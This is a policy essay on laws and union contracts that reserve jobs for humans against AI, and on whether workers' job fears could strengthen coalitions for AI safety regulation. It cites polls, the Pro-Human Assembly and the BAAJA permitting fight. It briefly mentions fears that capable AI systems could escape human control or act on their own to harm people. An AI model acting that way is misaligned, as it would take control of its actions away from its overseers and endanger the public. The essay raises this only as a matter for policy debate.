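If safety is the reason for reserving jobs for humans, the rules should cover jobs in which mistakes injure people. They should also include a test that AI could pass, after which employers would no longer need a human.

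Many jobs fit more than one explanation for why rules reserve them for humans. Therapists, for example, have a high repugnance score and professional associations, and bad advice could harm their patients. Jobs with only one of these features are the most useful for telling the explanations apart.

### Therapy, nursing and teaching

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and client records, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically or detect clients' emotions.

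Nevada's law took effect a month earlier. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, which seems to rule out the AI-drafted treatment plans that Illinois allows. Public schools may not use AI for the mental health duties of counselors, psychologists and social workers. Friis and Riley give school psychologists as an example of a job that AI could do but people don't want it to.

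Neither law gives an AI system a way to qualify. The Illinois act is meant to protect consumers from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", but it would still bar a chatbot from providing therapy even if the chatbot matched good therapists in clinical trials. If safety were their only concern, the legislators would more likely have set a standard for AI to meet. But they may have been thinking only of the chatbots of 2025, and they can amend the law later.

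The text of the Illinois act doesn't mention jobs, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". In Nevada, the state's association of social workers takes credit for leading the campaign. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* describes unregulated AI therapy as a danger to the public and to the integrity of licensed professionals. The Nevada Assembly passed the bill 42 to 0, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy. Moral feeling, professional lobbying and safety all favored these laws, so they are weak evidence of which mattered most.

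Nurses in Oregon got much less protection. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers seek to specify only humans can be nurses* (2025) describes the outcry after the company Hippocratic AI compared the $9 hourly cost of its software with a nurse's $90 wage. State representative Travis Nelson, a nurse, proposed banning any "nonhuman" entity from using the title of nurse. He also wanted to let patients opt out of treatment that involves AI, but doubted that such a bill could pass before the session ended.

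The state Senate then narrowed the proposal. As amended, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) reserves eight titles for humans, including registered nurse and nurse practitioner, but not the word "nurse" alone. The governor signed it on June 24, 2025, according to Bill Sponsor, another legislative tracker. The law doesn't restrict the work itself, so it is not fully a human-only rule. *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (Dietz, 2025) lists a House vote of 53 to 4 for the earlier version and no cost to the state, which makes the law easy to support.

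Illinois also requires a qualified faculty member to teach each community college course and forbids colleges to use AI as the "sole source of instruction" instead, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*. The word "sole" was a late addition. An earlier text, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859*, simply barred courses from using AI in place of a primary instructor. Safety doesn't explain this rule well, since a bad course rarely injures anyone. State senator Mike Porfirio said the measure would "protect the jobs of our teachers" and secure a legitimate education for students, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors*.

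### Dockworkers, writers and actors

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have stronger limits on automation than nurses in Oregon do, even though the public probably has little moral objection to automating dock work. The work involves no caring or spiritual guidance, and Americans would let AI replace conveyor operators, who also move goods with machines.

Those limits are in the *Master Contract* between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and USMX, the employers' group, which runs until September 30, 2030. It bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are fully automated, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". That definition alone would allow a terminal with very few workers, but other clauses restrict remote operation. Employers may not use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore. They may operate new yard cranes remotely,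 but need at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time.

The union can delay most other technology but not veto it. An employer must first negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. A terminal that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day. Fortune (2025) reports that ports gained more leeway to modernize but must hire new workers when they do. The ILA president's description of the deal as "full protection against automation" overstates it.

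The dockworkers had shut down container shipping on both coasts with a three-day strike in October 2024, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Their previous contract already prohibited full automation, as S&P Global (2023) reported, so the union was defending and extending a ban it had already won. Safety doesn't seem to have been the reason for keeping humans, because the contract lists it among the things employers should improve while protecting the workforce.

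Screenwriters also won their rules in a contract. The Writers Guild of America struck in 2023, partly over AI, and the guild's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the resulting terms. AI does not count as a writer. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives them. If it gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to fix, it must treat the writer as the first author, so it can't pay the lower fee for a rewrite. These terms protect the pay and credit of writers a studio hires, but don't require it to hire any.

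The writers' 2026 contract keeps these terms and requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, and it runs until May 1, 2030 (WGA 2026).

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated a contract with producers that covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but don't depict anyone identifiable. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers agree that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain over its use, and the union can seek damages greater than what an actor would have earned. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. More than 91% of voting members approved it, on a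 turnout of about 19% (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*).

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the union expects this uncertainty, and a process that could take about a month, to deter studios. Studios had rejected the idea of a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, which would have required a producer to pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap thinks no union could negotiate an outright ban. Even when the public wants to protect a job and a union defends it, the result may therefore be rules that make using AI slower and more expensive rather than a ban.

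### Trucks, call centers and courts

California's legislature twice passed bills to require a human on board driverless trucks weighing more than about 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). In his first veto message, quoted by StateScoop, Newsom called the bill unnecessary because the state could already regulate the trucks. In the second, *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them.

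On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles opened the state's roads to driverless heavy trucks. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver on board, then for another 500,000 miles without one, before it can get a permit for commercial use. At least 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. Trucks carrying hazardous materials or bulk liquids must still have a driver.

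This is close to what a safety-based rule should look like, because the company can drop the driver once it has met the conditions. The therapy laws have no equivalent. Mileage is still a crude test of safety, since it measures only how far the trucks have driven.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the California DMV in August over its rules allowing large driverless trucks. Teamsters California (2026) presented the lawsuit as a way to protect the public from dangerous trucks. In an earlier statement, the union warned that the rules put "our streets, our highways and our jobs in jeopardy" (Safety+Health, *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*). Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get approval to test heavy autonomous trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).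 The dispute could pass to California's next governor (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

In July 2025 U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which the Communications Workers of America supports. The bill would make companies disclose when a caller is talking to AI and transfer the caller to a human in the United States on request. It would also penalize companies that move call centers abroad. The public doesn't seem to find AI in this job repugnant, since Eriksson and colleagues' participants rated AI customer service without human involvement as clearly acceptable. If Di Tella and Rodrik's results apply, the penalties for moving call centers abroad may win more support than the AI rules.

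China has no independent unions, but it also reserves a job for humans. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court told the country's courts that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. That wording is as close to principle-based resistance as any American rule here. The rule also matches public feeling, since AI judges ranked high among the fears that Dong and colleagues recorded in China. But judges wrote the rule, so they may also have been protecting their own work.

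### Separating the explanations

| Workers | Public attitude | Organization | Safety argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists (Illinois, Nevada) | Replacement repugnant | Professional associations | Strong | AI therapy banned |
| Nurses (Oregon) | Wants human review of medical AI | Associations and unions | Strong | Eight titles reserved |
| Community college instructors (Illinois) | Unclear | Unions | Weak | AI can't be the only teacher |
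| Dockworkers (East and Gulf Coasts) | Probably permissive | Very strong | Weak | No full automation until 2030 |
| Screenwriters | Artists' work protected | Strong | None | Pay and credit rules |
| Actors | Artists' work protected | Strong | Weak | Conditions on synthetics |
| Truck drivers (California) | Fear of self-driving vehicles | Strong | Strong | Two vetoes, driverless trucks allowed |
| Call-center workers (US) | Permissive | Moderate | Weak | Federal bill |
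| Judges (China) | AI judges feared | Control their own courts | Strong | AI can't replace judges |
| Childcare workers (US) | Replacement repugnant | Weak | Strong | Older staffing rules only |
| Clergy (US) | Replacement repugnant | Not organized as a workforce | None | No rule among these cases |
| File clerks, programmers (US) | Permissive for clerks | Weak | Weak | No rule among these cases |

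Dockworkers provide the clearest evidence that organized power protects jobs. Their contract also covers port clerks, who record deliveries, keep time and plan where containers will go on a ship. Other clerks do similar record-keeping, but none of these rules protects clerks outside the ports. File clerks have the lowest repugnance score on Friis and Riley's list, and the public is unlikely to feel more strongly about port records than about other records, so a clerk's protection seems to depend on belonging to the dockworkers' union.

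Programmers are well paid but have little union organization, and none of these rules protects them either. High pay alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to win such a rule. Although Friis and Riley find that resisted occupations tend to pay more, those without a union or licensing board may struggle to win protection.

Truck drivers show that organization isn't always enough. They had a strong union, a serious safety argument, majorities in the legislature, and a public that mostly fears self-driving vehicles, but one governor could still stop both bills. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes similar wariness of driverless trucks as they move from testing to deployment.

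The dockworkers could bargain directly with employers, without needing a governor's signature, because employers need them to unload ships. A strike by truck drivers would put much less pressure on a company with driverless trucks, and might bring it new customers. Organized labor may therefore protect workers best before automation arrives, while employers still need them. The actors and writers are in this position too, because studios can't yet make most films without them.

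Childcare workers are the hardest test for the idea that moral feeling explains these rules. Their work ranks second on the repugnance scale, but they are poorly organized, since many work in small centers or private homes, and none of the new AI rules mentions them. This is weak evidence that moral feeling doesn't matter, because nobody sells a robot that can run a nursery, so legislators have little reason to ban one.

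Older rules already protect childcare workers to some extent. American states limit how many children each adult in a licensed childcare center may look after, so a center that replaced its staff with robots would break the rules, however good the robots were. States introduced these limits to keep children safe, long before people worried about AI and even though childcare workers had no powerful union. This supports the safety explanation and suggests that a count of new AI laws will miss some of the most important protections. The first political fight over AI childcare might therefore be about whether to relax an old rule, with the public's moral feelings helping to defend it.

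Clergy have the highest repugnance score, yet the Illinois therapy act does not restrict religious counseling. Legislators could oppose AI priests and still not ban them, because American governments generally avoid telling churches who may lead them, and congregations can enforce their own preferences.

How well workers are organized comes closest to explaining which of them got new AI rules, but these cases can't show how much each factor contributes. Disputes that involve strong unions attract more attention, so they are easier to find. A better comparison would start with all 940 of Friis and Riley's occupations and record which have AI rules, how many of their workers belong to unions or professional associations, and how often mistakes injure people. It would also have to include failed bills, or it would miss cases like the California trucks.

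Supporters of many of these rules publicly cite safety, even when the rules also protect jobs, perhaps because voters and judges find safety more persuasive than self-interest. The Teamsters' concern about safety could be sincere, but a union that worried only about crashes would presumably accept driverless trucks once they were clearly safer than human drivers, and the Teamsters don't offer to do so in the public statements on the lawsuit.

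### When the work moves but the human stays

A rule can keep a human in a job while AI does most of the work. How much human work the rule protects depends on which task it reserves for people.

Oregon's law reserves only titles, such as "registered nurse." A hospital could have software phone patients, answer their questions and remind them to take their medicine, and the law would apply only if the software used a protected title. The law wouldn't stop the hospital from replacing a nurse with software, though other rules on nursing may limit what the hospital can do.

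The Illinois college law reserves a position in each course for a qualified faculty member, but it doesn't limit how many courses or students one person can have. Suppose ten instructors each teach three courses. If AI gave most of the lessons and marked the homework, three instructors might each cover ten courses. AI would not be the sole source of instruction in any course, but seven instructors would be out of work.

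The Illinois therapy act protects more human work because it reserves the conversation with the client. If a treatment plan takes an hour to write and five minutes to check, a therapist can approve 12 AI-drafted plans in the time it took to write one. But she still has to sit with every client, which is most of the job. A law that reserved only the approval of treatment plans would let a clinic use AI for the sessions as well.

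A final signature is especially weak protection if the signer has no time to read. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which Newsom signed in 2024, requires physicians to review AI decisions that deny insurance coverage, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A physician who had to review 300 denials in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each. Patients who want a human to make the decision would get little of what they want, and the insurer would need far fewer physicians than if physicians made each decision from the start.

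The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't assume that a refusal is exempt from the rule because an employee signed it. The right belongs to the loan applicant, so it doesn't depend on how well loan officers are organized.

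The actors' contract also allows a performance to move to AI while some of the money still goes to a human. A digital replica is a computer-generated version of a real performer. When a producer has to justify using a synthetic performer, a replica may count as human performance, according to the Association of Talent Agents. A studio could use a replica of an actor who never came to the set, provided it met the rules on consent and pay. That protects the actor's income better than a synthetic performer would, but it doesn't protect the makeup artist and driver who would have worked that day.

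### The case against human-only rules

Human-only rules can be expensive. Experienced dockworkers have earned a basic wage of $54 an hour since October 2026. If software let one person safely supervise four yard cranes, the one-operator rule would still require four people during the hours it applies, adding $162 an hour in basic wages alone. Shippers would probably pass some of that on to customers. Fortune reports that port operators also argue American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

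On driverless trucks, the union's critics cite cost and safety. William Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 that the biggest problems are finding and keeping drivers and preventing accidents (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union once adapted to new technology and helped spread it. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer, a rule that keeps humans in charge could lead to more deaths.

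Supporters can reply that savings for employers may never reach customers, while the losses fall on particular workers and towns. Comparing Hippocratic AI's $9 software with a $90 nurse can also mislead, because the software was for "low risk, non-diagnostic" tasks over the phone, which are only part of what a nurse does. And human operators give injured people someone to hold responsible. Jefferson Public Radio quotes William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, asking who gets sued if an AI system makes a mistake. But a law could make the developer or hospital liable without requiring a human to do the work.

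A more serious objection to the therapy laws is that they could limit access to care. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that the state could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The laws may do the most harm to people who can't afford a therapist, such as the uninsured adults who turned to AI more often than others in KFF's poll.

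Both laws leave people some alternatives. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and Nevada's ban on products covers only systems that companies program specifically for mental health care. Someone on a waiting list can probably still confide in a general chatbot. But the laws may keep out products that experts have designed and tested for therapy, while people turn to chatbots that weren't built for it. A state could avoid this by letting a specialized system qualify through clinical trials, with a human on call for emergencies. Legislators who object on principle would presumably refuse, and their refusal would help show how much of the support for the ban is about safety.

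Human-only rules may also protect people who are already better off. Friis and Riley worried that public resistance would do this, and organized power could worsen the effect if the workers with the best contracts also get the best protection. By October 2029 an experienced dockworker's basic wage will be $63 an hour, far more than most childcare workers earn. Oregon's law is a partial exception because its eight titles include certified nursing assistant, a low-paid job, but it protects only the title. Unions can reply that dockworkers earn so much because they organized, and that other workers could do the same.

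Employers and workers can share the gains from a machine without requiring a human to operate it. Shipping containers reduced the amount of cargo that dockworkers loaded and unloaded piece by piece. Since 1960, carriers have paid "container royalties" on cargo that union members don't pack or unpack. Under USMX's current contract, carriers pay $40 for wage supplements and $20 for health care on a container with 20 tons of such cargo on a full container ship. The Tilly Tax would have applied a similar idea to synthetic actors. Such payments might suit workers who mainly care about income, but paying therapists wouldn't satisfy people who think therapy should come from a human.

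## What job fears offer to AI safety coalitions

People who want AI safety policy worry that a very capable AI system could escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people, and they want governments to make developers guard against these dangers. Their proposals would cost a rich industry money. Unlike dockworkers, who can close a port, they have few ways to force anyone to listen. An alliance with workers who fear for their jobs could bring them votes and some of the organized power that won dockworkers and screenwriters limits on AI.

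The argument for this alliance has four premises:

1. More voters worry about job losses from AI than about an AI catastrophe.
2. Those voters blame the companies that develop AI.
3. They will support rules that also make a catastrophe less likely.
4. The alliance will survive when some of its members can win protections of their own.

### Which fear is more common

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted in early 2025 that jobs could come to dominate the debate about AI. People notice when they or their friends lose work, job security affects how they vote, and politicians are used to campaigning on jobs. He points to the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build computing capacity for AI. Executives promised enormous changes to science and productivity, but reporters kept asking about unemployment.

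By autumn 2026, however, fear of losing control of AI was also widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which about 8 in 10 US adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. That autumn, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

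These answers give little support to the premise that job loss worries more voters than losing control of AI does, but they don't prove that the two fears affect votes equally. Respondents could call every goal important, and most also called economic growth and the environment important. Someone who wants AI under human control may be thinking of a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis, not of a system that escapes its developers. Job loss may also be easier to picture. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that job loss was his greatest concern about AI, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

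An alliance could still be worthwhile if the two fears are equally common. Unions have paid staff, lobbyists and members who can strike, and safety advocates would gain those even if they gained no extra voters.

### Developers, employers and blame

Americans don't much trust businesses with AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, while 41% had no trust at all. In March, 76% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI.

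AI executives have also made themselves easy to blame for job losses by predicting them. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment up to 20%.

But distrust is only indirect evidence of blame, and both polls asked about businesses in general. If an insurer replaces its claims clerks with AI, the clerks could blame the insurer, the AI's developer or the government that allowed it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI. Some voters may blame none of these and want limits on imports instead, as in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment.

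If the clerks blame the insurer, they are most likely to demand severance pay or limits on layoffs, neither of which would make the developer's next model safer.

### Restricting use and slowing development

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults in March and found that more of them wanted the government to restrict the use of AI than to promote it. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to favor restriction. This fits the idea that job fears create support for rules, although a general dislike of AI may explain both views.

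Both polls asked about the *use* of AI. The risk of a catastrophe depends more on how capable the models are and how carefully developers test and secure them. Even if a law kept hospitals from replacing nurses with AI, a developer could still build a model able to help someone design a virus. Such laws might slow developers a little by reducing their revenue, but they would have to cover a large part of the economy to reduce it much.

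The September CBS poll is more useful to safety advocates because it asked about AI development, which Americans wanted to slow but not stop. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned about jobs, so a slower pace may have seemed a way to get the benefits with less harm. Voters with these views could support tests that delay a new model by a few months, but they would be harder to persuade to support a permanent ban.

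People can also want AI to slow down for different reasons. A bookkeeper may hope to retire before AI takes her job, while a safety researcher wants time to learn how to control more capable systems. A ten-year ban on replacing bookkeepers with AI would satisfy the bookkeeper but do almost nothing for the researcher. A rule would serve both only if it slowed the development of the most capable models, or at least made developers show that a model is safe before selling it.

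### Unions and the Pro-Human Assembly

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, debated AI at its national convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, leaders of its 65 member unions called for significant regulation, and in a resolution that passed easily, delegates told politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, complained of "a dearth of leadership" among elected officials. Chrissy Lynch, head of the Massachusetts branch, dismissed a recent order on AI by California's governor as "just more research".

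Speakers at the convention attacked software that monitors workers, digital replicas, discriminatory algorithms and companies that use personal data to set prices. Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, accused billionaires of wanting to "de-skill" and replace nurses. These are harms from AI that employers can already buy. Testing the most capable models for catastrophic risks would do little about any of them, so the unions and safety advocates both wanted regulation, but not necessarily the same rules.

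Union leaders and safety advocates met more directly at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, organized the event and is also behind a declaration that calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) describes an unusually mixed group of planned speakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, several union leaders, actors, a Republican senator and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then quit Anthropic over safety fears. A Catholic archbishop and a leader of the National Association of Evangelicals were also due to speak. Americans find the idea of replacing clergy with AI more repugnant than replacing any other workers, but these two probably mattered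 more to the organizers as leaders of large congregations.

Sanders and Bannon both attacked the technology industry's power but called for opposite policies toward China. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" China from American AI, including chips. The disagreement matters for safety policy because many people oppose slowing American AI for fear that China would take the lead. A treaty would address that objection by slowing both countries. Bannon's plan would do so by holding China back, but it would also make China less likely to cooperate. A president could threaten a cutoff to press China into a treaty, but would have little left to threaten after carrying it out.

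Sanders also said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their NPR article *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, Javaid and Huo (2026) also described Sanders's and Bannon's proposals as far apart.

Other speakers meant different things by safety. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios that politicians should make safety as important as innovation. Her example of a solution was her union's agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted laws to protect children and warned against accepting a bad AI law in exchange for them. Companies could fully meet both women's demands without reducing the risk that a more capable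 model escapes control.

The Assembly brought these groups together in public, and politicians of both parties could see that worry about AI extends well beyond researchers. But two weeks later, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

### The data center moratorium

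Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. This would affect catastrophic risk more directly than most labor laws, because it would limit how fast developers could add the computing power they use to train their most capable models. However, it would not close existing data centers, and companies could still make training more efficient or build abroad.

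The proposal draws on strong local opposition to data centers. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Mills Rodrigo describes local protests against data centers as the most visible opposition to AI in the country, and reports that voters backed several measures against the centers in the midterms.

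Someone who objects to a data center near her home may not mind one 200 miles away. If she is worried about her electricity bill, a rule that makes the data center pay for its own power lines might satisfy her. Safety advocates want computing power to grow more slowly, wherever data centers are built and whoever pays for their electricity.

The moratorium also divides the people the alliance most needs. Lynch and other leaders at the AFL-CIO convention opposed it, and Lynch argued that "we can build data centers responsibly". Weingarten appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled moratorium legislation, but said over the summer that her union did not support a national moratorium.

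### A permitting law that became a fight about AI

In November these divisions affected a much larger bill. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, known as BAAJA, is a law about permits for energy and other infrastructure, and it doesn't regulate AI models. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, explains its main provisions:

- It limits lawsuits over permits, and the scope and length of reviews under two major environmental laws.
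- It protects permits that the government has already issued, which renewable energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had obstructed their projects.
- It gives federal authorities more power to approve large electricity transmission lines.
- It aims to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

*Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (Treisman, NPR, 2026) reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators unveiled the bill on September 30 and that the Senate passed it with little debate on November 19. The House passed it at the start of December, and Trump signed it on December 3.

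Opponents objected that faster permits would mean more data centers, with less chance for residents to stop them. Three Democratic senators proposed barring data centers from national forests and Interior Department land. *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026) reports that two of the senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, held up a key vote over the issue. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and said it took power away from local, state and tribal authorities. On November 30, protesters gathered at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader.

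Much of the opposition had older causes. Environmental groups feared that the law would weaken safeguards on gas pipelines, and critics said it would reduce the role of Native American tribes in protecting historic sites. Heatmap News reports that within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their public messages. The connection had some basis, since Heatmap rejects some supporters' claim that the law won't help data centers at all. But the protests are weaker evidence of anger about AI than they first appear, because organizers chose to emphasize the most unpopular thing the bill would help build.

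The bill passed even though data centers were unpopular. Republicans provided most of the votes, and in both chambers far more Democrats voted against it than for it. Heatmap News, in an analysis that favors the law, notes that the Democrats who broke with environmental groups were supporting a bill that labor unions had endorsed. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers welcomed the opportunities it would create for skilled workers (*Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). Some unions opposed more data centers partly because they feared AI's effect on jobs, while others wanted the work of building them.

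### Why many unions hold back

| Union | Members | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions | Construction workers in 14 unions | Partnership with OpenAI to train workers |
| Boilermakers | Skilled trades workers | Welcomed BAAJA |
| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers and others | Wants AI safeguards, but no moratorium |
| National Education Association | Teachers and others | Opposed BAAJA |
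| National Nurses United | Nurses | Opposed BAAJA |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | Opposed BAAJA |
| International Longshore and Warehouse Union | West Coast dockworkers and others | Opposed BAAJA |
| Office and Professional Employees International Union | Office workers | President wants unions to unite against data centers |

Construction unions have the clearest reason to hold back from AI safety coalitions. Mills Rodrigo reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. A branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. A moratorium on data centers could put an electrician there out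 of a well-paid job this year, while AI that can rewire a building may be much further away.

The building trades unions can also block the other unions. They have been among the leading opponents of state and national limits on data centers, and the AFL-CIO has to keep them and the nurses in the same federation. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes how they have joined businesses to promote "common-sense" rules for data centers. Such rules could address local complaints while letting construction continue.

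Some unions outside the building trades have also made agreements with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. This gives the union some influence over how schools adopt AI, and a reason not to campaign to stop it. Mills Rodrigo points out that many workers' retirement savings also depend on AI, because they are invested in a stock market whose value AI companies have raised.

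The unions that opposed BAAJA had mixed motives. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate advocacy site, reports that Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, wrote to Congress about Americans' concern for their jobs, communities and health. Public-employee unions were concerned that the law threatened federal jobs, since it would leave less reviewing to do. The letter from the West Coast dockworkers' union (ILWU, 2026) discusses environmental review, rivers, water and energy costs, and data centers on public land, but it doesn't mention automation, which dockworkers on the other coasts have fought for years.

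Tyler Turner, the president of the office workers' union, has made the fullest argument for resisting together. In August, an official of the electricians' union wrote in *The New York Times* that the public should support data centers if it wanted to keep using apps and chatbots. Turner replied in *The Guardian* that unions must consider what the technology in those data centers will do to workers. Turner's members have a strong reason to want allies because office workers can't count on as much public sympathy as nurses or teachers.

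### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht thinks safety advocates have three options once jobs become central to AI politics, and that each could harm their cause.

AI safety advocates could ally with workers and industries that AI threatens, which would help those who want to slow development so that safety research can catch up. For example, safety advocates sought and won the actors' union's support for SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Leicht worries most that such alliances would lead officials who favor AI to see safety policy as one more attempt to block it.

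Safety advocates could instead ally with AI's supporters. Many advocates also expect advanced AI to bring great benefits and disagree with the industry mainly about the danger along the way. But if voters then turned against AI over jobs, a new government might reject safety policy along with the companies that had accepted it.

Staying neutral would let safety advocates offer technical proposals to whoever was in power. Leicht doubts this would work for costly measures such as slowing development, because politicians rarely take on a rich industry without public pressure. A single organization could also spoil the strategy by taking sides, since opponents would use that organization to portray all safety advocates as partisan.

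In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht predicted that Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to campaign against AI. Democrats already criticize large corporations, and their voters include more of the young, urban office workers whose jobs AI threatens. Republicans were in government while AI spread, had appeared in public with technology executives, and relied on their donations. They could also tell voters that AI would replace office jobs in the cities with construction and factory jobs elsewhere. Leicht warned against assuming that job losses would produce support for strong AI regulation, because parties can campaign on jobs without regulating AI.

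BAAJA fits this prediction well. At the signing, Trump promised new factories, power plants and refineries, and several construction unions agreed that the law would create work. Public opinion fits it less well. In a May poll, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Some prominent Republicans, including Florida's governor Ron DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley, have become more critical of AI. Few respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters have not yet divided firmly along party lines, so safety advocates may still be able to work with both parties, as the Assembly tried to do.

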